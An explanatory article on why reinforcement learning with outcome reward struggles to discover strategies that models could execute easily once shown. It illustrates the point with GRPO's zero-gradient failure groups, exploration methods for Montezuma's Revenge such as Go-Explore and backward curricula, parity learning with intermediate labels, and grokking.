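# Why learning a strategy from outcome reward is harder than running it once found

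## Finding a strategy and carrying it out

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule rates the result, and an update makes highly rated behaviour more likely. The method produced programs that play Atari games and Go, and AI companies now use it to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to solve mathematics problems, write code and operate software tools. In many of these uses, the only feedback is a 1 or a 0 from a checker that compares the final answer with the right one. This feedback is called outcome reward because it depends only on the final result, not on the steps that led to it.

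A model that learns from outcome reward has to produce a whole working strategy before it receives any reward for it. Discovery, which is finding a strategy through training, is therefore a separate problem from execution, which is running the strategy correctly once the model has it. A model may go through a million attempts without finding a method that it could follow almost perfectly if someone showed it how. So training can stall for a long time on a task the model is well able to do, and a long record of failure is weak evidence about how the same model will perform once it has the part of the strategy it was missing.

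### Attempts, rewards and the update rule

In the standard vocabulary, set out in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023), an agent (the program) observes its situation, chooses an action and may then receive a reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, in practice a neural network that gives each available action a probability. One run from start to finish is an attempt, which papers also call an episode, trajectory or rollout. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) applies these terms to language models: the policy is the model, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an attempt is the whole response. The response often includes a chain of thought,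 which is intermediate reasoning that the model writes before its answer.

The basic update is the policy gradient, which OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of the company's Spinning Up course, derives in a few lines. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives action a in situation s, τ for an attempt, R(τ) for its reward, and J for the average reward that training tries to raise. The probability of an attempt is a product: the probability of each action times the probability of each response from the environment. A logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out, because they do not depend on the network's weights. What remains is the direction in which to change the weights:

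∇J = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here E is an average over attempts, and the sum runs over the steps of one attempt. Each term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in the weights that would make that step more likely. The trainer can't average over every possible attempt, so it averages over a sample of them.

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the update raises the probability of every step in a successful attempt and ignores failed attempts. A batch with no successes therefore gives a gradient estimate of exactly zero. The true gradient also shrinks as success becomes rarer, because it equals the chance of success times the average push from successful attempts. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that, in a task shaped like a chain, the gradient and many of its higher derivatives are exponentially small in the length of the chain. A method that stops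 when the gradient is close to zero would therefore stop at its starting point.

### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

Language-model training often uses a relative of this rule, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of attempts at the same question, and each attempt i receives a reward rᵢ. Its advantage measures how it did against the rest of its group:

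Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

The advantage replaces R in the policy gradient, and under outcome reward every token of an attempt gets the same advantage. The full formula also limits how far one update can move the model and adds a penalty (the KL term) for drifting from a reference copy.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes DeepSeek's best-known reasoning model, uses sixteen attempts per question. If one attempt succeeds, the mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. The success gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26, so the update strongly favours the attempt that worked. If eight succeed, the advantages are +1 and −1. If none succeeds, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *F-GRPO* (2026) does, to make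 the advantage 0 instead of 0/0. The advantages are also zero if all sixteen succeed. In both cases only the KL term remains, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, and that term carries no information about the problem.

In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, with sixteen attempts in each group. Nearly 45% of groups contained no correct attempt early in training, and about 35% still contained none at the end. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that the share of problems with no correct attempt correlates strongly with worse relative test performance (r = −0.86). The correlation alone does not show that these failures cause the worse performance, since a weaker model will also fail whole groups more often.

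When all sixteen attempts fail, scoring failures as −1 instead of 0 changes nothing in GRPO, because identical penalties cancel just as zeros do. In the plain policy gradient, it would push the model away from whatever it tried, but a result in OpenAI's chapter implies that adding a constant to every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged, so the extra pushes are noise. Feng and colleagues take a better approach and penalize wrong answers in proportion to the model's confidence in them. The failures then differ from one another, so the group yields a gradient again. Their version beat ordinary GRPO on a standard mathematics benchmark with two models, with the gains concentrated on the harder problems. It steers a model away from the mistakes it is most confident in and widens the search, but it doesn't show which untried answer is right.

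Whether a group contains a success depends on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 10%, a group of sixteen has an 81% chance of at least one success. At p = 0.1%, the chance is 1.6%. In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, Beliaev (2026) uses "dead zone" for problems where this chance, called pass@k for a group of k attempts, is close to zero. He argues that the useful signal scales roughly with p(1 − p), which peaks when half the attempts succeed, though he says this is an intuition and not a proof. Researchers dispute what changes in pass@k show about reinforcement learning, as discussed below with the Manufactoria puzzles.

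The best-known successes of outcome reward started with models that already earned reward fairly often. DeepSeek trained one model by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding correct answers and correct formatting, and its single-attempt score on AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model could already solve about one problem in six before this training, so the result is strong evidence that outcome reward can improve an existing skill but much weaker evidence that it can find one from nothing.

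### Ten steps with four choices each

A small example lets us calculate how hard it is to find a strategy. Suppose a task has ten steps, and each step has four choices, only one of which is right. Any wrong choice makes the attempt fail, and the learner finds out only at the end whether it succeeded.

A learner that guesses succeeds with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or once in 1,048,576 attempts on average. With groups of sixteen attempts, about one group in 65,536 would contain a success, and the learner would learn nothing from the others.

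If the learner instead starts one step from the end, with the first nine steps already done correctly, it has one choice to get right and needs about four tries. Once it has learned that step, it starts two steps from the end, finds the new step in about four more tries, and then plays the last step as before. Repeating this for all ten steps takes about 40 tries. The tries add up because the learner settles one step at a time, instead of multiplying as they do when it has to guess all the steps at once.

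Salimans and Chen (2018) ran a two-choice version of this experiment in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*. Their agent walks along a cliff of N positions. One action moves it forward, the other drops it off the edge and back to the beginning, and the only reward is at the far end. A standard policy-gradient learner starting from the beginning needed a number of steps that grew exponentially with N. When the starting point moved gradually back from the end, the number of steps grew only quadratically.

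The figure of 40 tries depends on two conditions. The first is that the learner retains each step after one success. Gradient updates don't guarantee this, since a single update usually just nudges the probabilities, but it matters little because even if each step needed a hundred successes, the total would be at most about 4,000 tries. The second condition, which is harder to meet, is that someone can place the learner partway along the correct path. In the cliff experiment, this was possible because a demonstration had already reached the end. Such a curriculum, in which easier training problems prepare the learner for harder ones, therefore depends on part of the discovery having been done in advance.

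Execution obeys the same arithmetic with much kinder numbers. If a learner gets step i right with probability qᵢ, and no mistake can be repaired, then

chance of finishing = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

A learner that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a ten-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Emadi (2026) notes in *The Critical Horizon* that at the same accuracy a hundred-step task succeeds only about 37% of the time, though on average 99 of the hundred steps are right. A learner that can notice and repair its mistakes will do better than this, because the calculation assumes that a single mistake fails the task.

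The table shows what happens between guessing and knowing. It applies the product rule to the ten-step task, then gives the chance that a group of sixteen attempts contains both a success and a failure. GRPO can learn from a group only if it contains both.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of finishing all ten | Chance that a group of 16 is informative |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (guessing) | 0.0001% | 0.0015% |
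| 50% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 75% | 5.6% | 60% |
| 90% | 35% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 90% | 80% |

A learner that gets each step right 50% of the time does much better than guessing, but outcome reward barely reflects that progress. At 75%, most groups provide a learning signal, and each improvement makes the next success more frequent. If we look only at its success rate, the learner seems stuck and then suddenly fast. Anything that raises per-step accuracy from 50% to 75%, whether earlier training, easier problems or a hint, can start improvement that outcome reward will then sustain without further help.

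### Three obstacles that share a name

Sparse reward, which is zero for almost everything an untrained learner does, creates at least three different obstacles, and a remedy for one may not help with another. People often call all of them credit assignment problems.

Exploration failure means that the learner never produces a success, so there is nothing to reinforce. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) includes a test for this called "deep sea". An agent descends a grid of N rows, moving left or right at each row, and earns a prize only if it moves right every time. Random play succeeds with probability 2⁻ᴺ. Each move to the right also carries a small penalty, so the immediate rewards favour moving left. Of the three learning methods compared on grids of up to 50 rows, only one, designed for efficient exploration, coped well with large grids.

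Once exploration produces a success, the learner faces the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which steps caused it. The ten-step task doesn't have this problem, because a success there proves that all ten steps were right. In a small example from Pignatelli and colleagues, the first move alone decides the outcome, but the policy gradient also reinforces every later move in a winning attempt. Over many attempts these updates cancel out, since irrelevant moves appear in failures as often as in successes, but the learner needs extra samples for this to happen, and more of them as attempts get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a software-repair setup in which an attempt averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such an attempt fails, a wrong tool call at the third turn and dozens of correct actions after it all receive the same penalty.

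Emadi puts a bound on this difficulty. If each later step preserves at most a fraction η of the statistical difference that a good or bad earlier step made, the number of outcomes needed to judge a step grows exponentially with its distance from the end. In one of his examples, a million outcomes are enough to judge steps up to about 110 places back when η is 0.9, but only about 32 places back when η is 0.7. However, the bound does not separate credit assignment from exploration failure. Under random guessing in the ten-step task, the outcome is almost always 0 whether or not the first step was right. Under the theory, this qualifies as faded signal, although the actual problem is the lack of successes to learn from.

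A model's capacity is what its size and design allow it to represent and compute, however it is trained. The "memory length" test of Osband and colleagues helps distinguish failures of capacity from failures of credit assignment. The agent sees one of two signals at the start, waits, and must choose the matching action at the end. Guessing succeeds half the time, so exploration cannot be the obstacle. Two of the agents learned nothing once the wait exceeded a single step, because their networks had no memory to hold the signal. This was a failure of capacity, and no reward scheme would have fixed it. A third agent, whose network did have a memory, performed well up to 30 steps and at chance beyond that. Its training procedure traced errors back through exactly 30 steps, so its failure was one of credit assignment.

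The first step in telling the obstacles apart is to count successes during training. Having none over a great many attempts suggests that exploration is the obstacle. Sixteen attempts are too few, since sixteen failures in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as high as 17%. If successes do occur but the learner improves slowly or not at all, the next step is to add dense supervision, which is feedback on intermediate steps or partial progress as well as the final result, and change nothing else. A sharp improvement points to credit assignment. Capacity can be tested by training the same network on complete correct attempts and then giving it fresh problems. If it solves them, capacity was not the obstacle. If it does not, capacity may be the obstacle, but training on demonstrations can also fail for other reasons.

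### Right answers without the steps

Supervised training removes the strict form of the exploration problem because it shows the model the correct answer instead of requiring the model to produce it first. The update raises the probability of that answer even if the model would never have given it, so there is always a gradient.

Suppose a question gives a starting digit and ten lookup tables, each of which turns one digit into another, and the label is the digit that comes out at the end. The model has to answer at once, so every lookup is a latent step, one the network does internally without writing it down. The gradient from the label "7" pushes the output towards 7, but the label doesn't give any of the nine digits in between. A network that does nine lookups correctly and gets the tenth wrong may do no better on the answer than one that guesses. A small change towards the right procedure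 may therefore not reduce the error, while memorizing that this question goes with 7 reduces it immediately.

So the update is no longer zero, but much of it can move the network toward something other than the strategy. If the training data includes the nine intermediate digits, by contrast, each lookup becomes a separate one-step problem with its own right answer, and the network can learn the ten lookups in any order.

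## Montezuma's Revenge, a game where random play earns nothing

The best-known case of exploration failure is Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 platform game that researchers run in its Atari 2600 version. The player searches an underground pyramid for keys and jewels while avoiding traps. The first level has 24 rooms. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), a player has to visit at least 15 of them to finish the level, pick up three of the four keys, and keep two of those keys until the third-to-last room.

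Most learners never get that far because the first room is too hard. The player has to climb down a ladder, cross to a rope and get down it, climb down a second ladder, jump over a moving skull and climb a third ladder to reach a key. The player earns nothing before reaching the key, which is worth 100 points. Opening a door with it earns 300. Salimans and Chen write the chance of getting the key as a product of five probabilities, one for each stage, using the same arithmetic as in the ten-step example. They estimate that random play earns about one reward every half a million steps.

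DeepMind's deep Q-network, the 2015 program that learned dozens of Atari games from screen pixels, scored close to zero on Montezuma's Revenge. *Learning to Play* (2026) attributes the low score to the game's long stretches without reward. The same design did well at Breakout and Pong, where even random play scores occasionally.

One reward per half-million steps still adds up to about fifty in 25 million steps, so a learner can find the first key. It then faces the same problem with the next reward. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for Rainbow, a much improved descendant of the deep Q-network. Rainbow averaged 0 points after 250,000 steps, 50 after 2.5 million and 544 after 25 million, which is little more than the 400 points available in the first room. A human player scored 4,753. According to *Go-Explore* (2019), a player needs precise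 sequences of hundreds of actions between later rewards. Planning programs that search through possible moves in the simulator scored 0, because the game has too many states to search.

### Bonuses for new places

One remedy is to give the agent a second reward for reaching situations it has rarely seen. In a small maze, a program can count the visits to each square and give a bonus that shrinks as the count rises. Plain counting fails on a screen of pixels because almost every screen differs in some detail from all earlier ones and would count as new.

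*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) gets around this with a pseudo-count. It uses a density model, which estimates how probable each screen is, given the screens so far. Suppose the model gives a screen probability ρ, then trains on that screen once, and its estimate rises to ρ′. If the model were simply counting, with n visits to this screen among N in total, the two estimates would be n/N and (n + 1)/(N + 1). Solving for n gives

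n = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

A large jump from ρ to ρ′ means the screen was unfamiliar, so n is small and the bonus is large. The model treats similar screens alike, so a room the agent has crossed a hundred times gets a high count even if the skull's position differs slightly each time. Salimans and Chen list 6,600 points for this method and 3,705.5 for the version in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which used a neural network as the density model.

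Random network distillation produces a similar signal without estimating probabilities. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) start with a network whose weights are random and never change. It turns each screen into a list of arbitrary numbers that are always the same for that screen. A second network learns to predict those numbers from the screens the agent visits. The bonus is its prediction error, which is small on familiar screens and large on new ones. The agent occasionally finished the first level. Burda and colleagues believe it was the first to beat the average human score without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. But the 6,600 points for pseudo-counts are also above the human average, so that figure was probably not a typical result measured the same way. Salimans and Chen warn that researchers had no standard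 way of scoring agents on this game.

Both kinds of bonus turn a sparse reward into a frequent one. An agent earns something the first time it reaches the rope, long before it touches the key. But the bonus rewards novelty, which doesn't always mean progress. An agent may keep earning the bonus from a source of random noise, because it can never learn to predict the noise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) addresses this by monitoring learning progress, meaning how much the agent's predictions are improving. On Montezuma's Revenge, its agent was earning points within 20 million steps, whereas random network distillation needed 50 million.

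### Starting next to the key

Salimans and Chen gave their agent a complete solution instead. They recorded one playthrough with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct their mistakes, and it scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes. The agent began training near the end of the recording, and they moved the starting point back towards the beginning as the agent improved.

The first key illustrates the method. The agent begins right in front of it, where a single jump earns the reward. Once it does this consistently, it begins halfway up the last ladder, then in front of the skull, then on the rope, and eventually at the real start of the room. In the full experiment, the starting point moved back whenever at least 20% of attempts matched or beat the demonstration's score from that point on. The agent received no reward for copying the human player. The recording only determined where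 the agent started, and its reward came from the game score.

The finished agent scored 74,500. It picked up diamonds that the human player had missed, and it used a key that reappears after a while, which the researchers had not known. Salimans and Chen found that the demonstration did not help unless the starting point moved gradually backwards through it. An earlier project had started attempts from states in human play without moving the starting point this way.

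In a post on OpenAI's website, Salimans and Chen concluded that exploration is harder than learning in games like this one. Learning in their experiment still took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, about 50 billion frames of play, and careful tuning of how random the agent's actions were. They never found settings that worked for the whole curriculum on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall, although the method removed most of the exploration there too.

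### Saving a place and returning to it

The backward curriculum only works if someone has already solved the game. In *First return, then explore* (2020), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues removed that requirement with a method called Go-Explore. They argue that earlier exploration methods have two faults, which they call detachment and derailment. Detachment happens when an agent loses track of a promising area and never goes back. Derailment happens when the random actions meant to discover new things knock the agent off its route back.

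Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached. It shrinks every screen to a coarse image and treats screens that look alike at that resolution as one place, called a cell. It then repeatedly picks a cell from the archive, favouring promising ones, restores the simulator to the exact state saved there, and plays random actions. It adds any new cells to the archive together with the actions that led to them. When it finds a shorter or higher-scoring route to a known cell, it replaces the old route.

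A random player at the start of the room has to get every stage right in one attempt. Go-Explore saves a lucky descent of the rope in its archive, so later attempts can start from the bottom of the rope. The total number of tries is then the sum of the tries each stage takes, as in the backward curriculum, and no human had to find the path first. The routes Go-Explore found scored 24,758 points on average, compared with 11,618 for the best previous method.

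But these routes are lists of button presses, so they work only if the game responds identically every time. The usual test of robustness is "sticky actions", in which the game ignores the player's new choice 25% of the time and repeats the previous action. If a route changes action twenty times, the chance that every change happens on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. A late change is not always fatal, but jumping over a skull requires precise timing.

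Go-Explore therefore has a second phase, which Ecoffet and colleagues call robustification. It trains a neural network with a modified version of the backward curriculum, using ten of the discovered routes as demonstrations, with sticky actions on. The network averaged 43,791 points, well above the scores of the routes it had learned from, because this phase is better at making small improvements to the score and could draw on the best of the ten. By contrast, the agent that Salimans and Chen had trained without sticky actions could execute its strategy only under conditions close to those it had trained in, and its score fell from 74,500 points to about 10,000 when they tested it with sticky actions.

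The programmers raised Go-Explore's average score to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million, by also telling it which features of the screen determine what counts as a new place: the room, the level, and the agent's position and keys.

The other condition is being able to reset to a saved state, which is trivial in a simulator and usually impossible for a physical robot. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a variant that trains a policy to return to a chosen cell. This variant can handle randomness throughout training, but it has to learn how to return as well as how to explore. For language models, resetting only means restoring the text so far, and researchers use this to start a model partway through a correct solution, as discussed below with hard mathematics problems.

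A simulated robot arm gives a cleaner comparison of resets and novelty bonuses. The arm earned a reward only for putting an object on a particular shelf. A standard policy-gradient learner never earned this reward in a billion frames. Neither did a learner with a novelty bonus based on the same cells that Go-Explore used, although it had 50 times as many frames as Go-Explore's exploration phase. Go-Explore found routes to all four shelves, and the policies trained on them succeeded in 99% of trials. Ecoffet and colleagues think derailment explains the difference, because the novelty-driven arm never learned to grasp reliably, so it could not return to the states that mattered.

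### Cheap paths and expensive policies

The strongest recent result on Montezuma's Revenge combines resets with a novelty signal. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, run many copies of the game at once, each taking random actions. When a copy loses a life, their program resets it to the state of the surviving copy with the highest score. Ties go to the copy whose screen is most novel, as measured by random network distillation. Points are so rare that novelty usually decides which copy is chosen. Over 100 runs, the paths found this way averaged 98,249 points. A backward curriculum then turned them into policies that averaged 196,312.

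The table compares average scores under sticky actions.

| Method | What found the path | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random network distillation (Burda and colleagues) | The learning agent, guided by novelty | 8,152 |
| Backward curriculum (Salimans and Chen) | A human player who could rewind the game | 10,000 |
| Go-Explore (Ecoffet and colleagues) | Random actions from saved states | 43,791 |
| Search with resets and novelty (Mhammedi and Cohan) | Random actions from the best surviving state | 196,312 |

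Mhammedi and Cohan also report that training the final policies took far more resources than finding the paths, so exploration was "effectively the easier part". This seems to contradict Salimans and Chen because the two pairs of researchers used different baselines. For a learner that must begin every attempt at the start of the game, finding the path is the main obstacle. With resets and a good rule for choosing where to resume, finding the path becomes easy, and most of the effort goes into turning one path into a policy that still works when the game behaves unpredictably.

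Larger networks alone probably do not explain the later agents' success. Salimans and Chen found that they needed a network much larger than was usual for Atari games to learn such a long demonstration, but they do not report training it from the start of the game without the demonstration, which would test the effect of size directly. In the exploration phases of Go-Explore and of Mhammedi and Cohan's method, no trained network chooses the actions. Random button presses from well-chosen starting points found paths worth 24,758 and 98,249 points, while a Rainbow network averaged 544 after 25 million steps of training. When Mhammedi and Cohan stopped using novelty to choose the starting points and left the rest of the search unchanged, exploration failed. In the cliff experiment, moving the starting point was enough even though the learner was only a table of action probabilities.

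### GPT-4o at the controls

Unlike all these agents, a language model has a general idea of what keys and ladders are for. Sasso and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts images, by showing it four frames of the game, listing the available actions and asking which one to take. It identified the goal of fetching the key but scored 0, because it could not time its movements well enough to carry out its plan.

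GPT-4o failed in the opposite way to the deep Q-network. It had the outline of the strategy from the beginning but could not execute it, so a demonstration of the route would have helped it little. The result is weak evidence about newer models, and choosing single actions from still frames is an awkward way to play a platform game. But it does show that carrying out a strategy can still be most of the difficulty after a model has described it correctly.

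One response is to split the work between two systems. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a planner to choose subgoals and a neural network to learn the actions that reach them. The researchers described the room to the planner with five facts: whether the agent is at each of three ladders or at the right-hand door, and whether it has the key. That description already breaks the long route into short pieces, much as saved states do. The test covers only the first room, where the maximum score is 400.

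## Parity and modular arithmetic, where success comes suddenly after a long plateau

Agents in Montezuma's Revenge learn little because they almost never earn a reward. On some other problems, a learner gets feedback on every example, yet its score stays flat for most of training. Researchers have closely studied two of these, parity and modular arithmetic (in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock), because the networks are small enough to analyze. Training on both is usually supervised, so the learner sees the right answer every time.

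In the parity problem, each example is a random string of n bits. A hidden set of k positions determines the label, which is "odd" if those positions contain an odd number of ones and "even" otherwise. The learner sees labeled strings and has to predict the labels of new ones, which in effect means finding the k positions.

### Why two right bits out of three are worth nothing

Suppose the hidden positions are A, B and C, and a learner has found A and B but not C. It predicts "odd" whenever A and B contain an odd number of ones.

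| A | B | C | Correct label | Prediction from A and B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | even | even | right |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | odd | even | wrong |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | odd | odd | right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | even | odd | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | odd | odd | right |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | even | odd | wrong |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | even | even | right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | odd | even | wrong |

The prediction is right in the four rows where C is 0 and wrong in the other four, so the learner does no better than chance. Adding an irrelevant bit D to the correct three also reduces accuracy to chance, because D flips the prediction half the time. Barak, Edelman and colleagues state the general rule in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) that, with random bits, the parity of any set except the correct one has zero correlation with the label. Someone testing sets one at a time therefore can't tell whether a wrong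 set is nearly correct. There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 positions from 50, and about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 32 from 64.

Each example rules out about half of the wrong sets, so twenty examples are usually enough to identify the right 3 positions among 50. If the labels contain no errors, Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous linear equations, finds the hidden set quickly even for large k. The difficulty comes from learning by gradient updates, which average over many examples.

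The difficulty of parity also differs from exploration failure. A learner trained on parity by outcome reward would be rewarded for half its guesses whichever wrong set of bits it used, so it could not use the rewards to choose which set to try next.

### Weights that move while the loss stands still

Neural networks can nevertheless learn parity when k is small. Barak and colleagues trained fifteen network designs on strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits with two to four hidden positions, using fresh examples at every step. With a suitable learning rate, each design solved every combination of string length and number of hidden positions in at least 20% of trials. A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, also did so when each update used at least 16 examples. For most designs, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) stayed at chance level for a long time, then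 dropped quickly.

Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million runs, which suggests that the network doesn't find the answer by random search, even though the long plateau and sudden success make it look that way. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, so some runs should have finished almost at once. Runs that began with the same weights also took similar times even when they saw different examples, so the starting weights mattered more than luck during training.

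They then measured the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. This number rose throughout the plateau, which makes it a progress measure, a quantity that improves gradually before the score does.

The zero-correlation rule covers only learners that test the parity of one set at a time, so the gradient of a neural network can still carry information about the hidden set. An untrained neuron can compute a rough function of the input, such as whether most of the bits are ones. This majority signal correlates weakly with the parities of many different sets, and more strongly with those of small sets than of slightly larger ones. With bits and labels written as +1 and −1, the gradient for bit i depends on the correlation between the majority signal and the label multiplied by bit i. If the hidden set has k bits, this product is a parity of k − 1 bits when bit i is in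 the set, because bit i cancels out, and a parity of k + 1 bits when it isn't. The gradient is therefore larger for the hidden bits. With five bits and a hidden pair, its size is 3/16 for each hidden bit and 1/16 for each of the others.

The difference shrinks quickly on larger problems. For this kind of neuron, the number of examples needed to detect it grows roughly as nᵏ⁻¹ for k hidden bits among n. Ignoring constant factors, that is 2,500 examples for 3 hidden bits among 50 and about 2 × 10¹⁵ for 10 hidden bits among 50. So gradient descent can find small parities without searching blindly, but large ones still require too many examples to be practical.

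Barak and colleagues explain the sudden drop in error with a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums together, each containing one hidden bit. Training increases each hidden bit's weight at a rate proportional to the product of the other hidden bits' weights, so growth accelerates. With k = 3, a weight grows 100 times faster when the other two are 10 than when they are 1. Accuracy hardly changes until the hidden bits outweigh the many irrelevant ones. They prove that as the number of bits grows, this network's error rate stays at or above 49% for nearly all of training. The ten-step task behaves similarly, because success there also depends on a product.

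The proofs for more ordinary networks require particular starting weights and very large batches, but the experiments also worked with other starting weights and even with one example per update. In two of the fifteen designs, the error fell steadily from the beginning with no plateau, so the plateau depends on the network as well as the task.

### Labels for the steps in between

Parity becomes much easier to learn if the training data includes intermediate results. With 32 hidden bits, these could be the parities of 16 pairs, then of 8 groups of four, and so on up to the final answer, making 31 labels in all. Each label depends on only two values that the learner already has in its data. With 64 input bits, the learner has to search 2,016 possible pairs to find the one behind a pair's label, instead of searching 1.8 × 10¹⁸ sets of 32 to find the one behind the final answer.

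Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved this for problems in which half the bits are hidden. With intermediate labels, a simple recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, can learn the task in a number of updates that grows polynomially with the number of bits. Without them, gradient descent needs exponentially many. They also trained a transformer the size of BERT-base, an early Google language model, on 32-bit strings. It learned the task easily with the intermediate labels but learned nothing in over 2 million steps without them.

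After training, the network works from its own intermediate results, which may be wrong. Wies and colleagues prove that its chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of its error rates on the individual steps. If each of the 31 steps fails 0.1% of the time, the final answer is wrong at most 3.1% of the time.

The guarantee extends to any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. A network can learn such a function efficiently if the training data contains enough intermediate results. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions are impossible to learn efficiently without those results. But someone has to supply them, and for parity that requires already knowing the hidden positions, just as the backward curriculum for Montezuma's Revenge required a recorded solution.

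*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves a stronger result for a one-layer transformer that writes out the intermediate parities. If the transformer receives the correct earlier results at every step (teacher forcing), it can learn the task in one update. If it has to build on its own results, it needs log₂ k updates for k hidden bits, or five for 32 bits, provided that a filter blocks later steps until the earlier ones work. These figures depend on a carefully chosen learning rate and on a network that is already built to compute the parity of two bits, so it only has to learn which two positions to combine at each step.

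Kim and Suzuki also prove that without intermediate labels, gradient methods need many more updates. Their proof assumes that an adversary may choose small errors in the gradients. They note that the earlier negative result used by Wies and colleagues holds only for certain errors of this kind. These theorems therefore describe a worst case, and the experiments are better evidence about ordinary training.

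In their own experiment, with 32 hidden bits among 64, a network trained only on final answers stayed at chance. Another network had labels for every step but built on its own intermediate results without a filter. It improved on many of the steps, but its final answers never beat chance because a mistake low in the tree ruins everything above it. Networks trained with either teacher forcing or the filter solved the problem. Step labels were necessary here, but they weren't enough without a way to keep errors from accumulating.

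The order of the worked steps matters too. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) trained transformers on parities of 100-bit strings with worked steps. When every example combined the bits in the same order, the number of examples needed hardly depended on k. When the order varied between examples, the number grew almost linearly with k, but was still much smaller than without steps.

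### When only some examples show the working

Text from the internet usually mixes bare answers with worked solutions. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) built a small version of this mixture using parity. Each example listed 50 bits, all of which counted toward the parity. A quarter of the examples then showed the running parity after each bit, and the rest showed only the answer.

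They first trained transformers to predict the next token, as language models do. After nearly 13 million examples, accuracy was still about 50% on the usual test, in which the model always chooses its most likely next token. When the model instead sampled tokens by probability, accuracy was 62.5%. It wrote out the steps in a quarter of its samples and got those answers right, and it guessed in the rest. So it had already learned a working strategy that the usual test didn't detect.

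Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer then raised accuracy to 100% after few further examples. To see why, suppose the model writes 100 responses, of which 25 work through the steps and 75 guess the answer. The trainer keeps only the correct ones, which are all 25 worked responses and about 37 of the guesses, so worked responses make up 40% of the training data. Tsilivis and colleagues show that once this share passes one third, a model that always chooses its most likely next token will write out the steps. Each round of filtering doubles the odds of a worked response, so a model that starts with 1% worked responses needs six rounds to pass one third.

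Even a shallow transformer can represent parity, but before reinforcement learning the model had seen too few examples to learn the one-step answer, and it rarely used the method it had learned. Outcome reward fixed this by making the model use that method, which came from the training data, more often. When Tsilivis and colleagues switched to reinforcement learning too early, some of the resulting models did not generalize. In a similar experiment with seven-digit multiplication, where only 10% of examples showed the working, the model never learned the worked method, and reinforcement learning failed.

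### Perfect on the training examples and wrong on the rest

In arithmetic modulo 12, 9 + 5 = 2, as on a clock. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) trained small transformers on part of a table of such calculations and tested them on the rest. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the 9,312 entries in a table of division modulo 97. The network answered nearly all of the training entries correctly within 1,000 steps. It improved very little on the other half until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to reach near-perfect accuracy on it. They named this late improvement grokking.

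The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. On another task, combining rearrangements of five objects, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40–50% when the network trained on about 25–30% of the table. With much more data, accuracy on training and unseen examples rose together and the delay largely disappeared.

This plateau has a different cause from the one in parity. A parity learner that gets fresh examples at every step can't predict any of them because it lacks a useful signal, whereas a network that groks has already fitted its training examples but is slow to generalize to others. Grokking is therefore not itself evidence about sparse reward. Parity can show either pattern. When Barak and colleagues reused a small fixed set of parity examples, the network memorized them first and generalized later.

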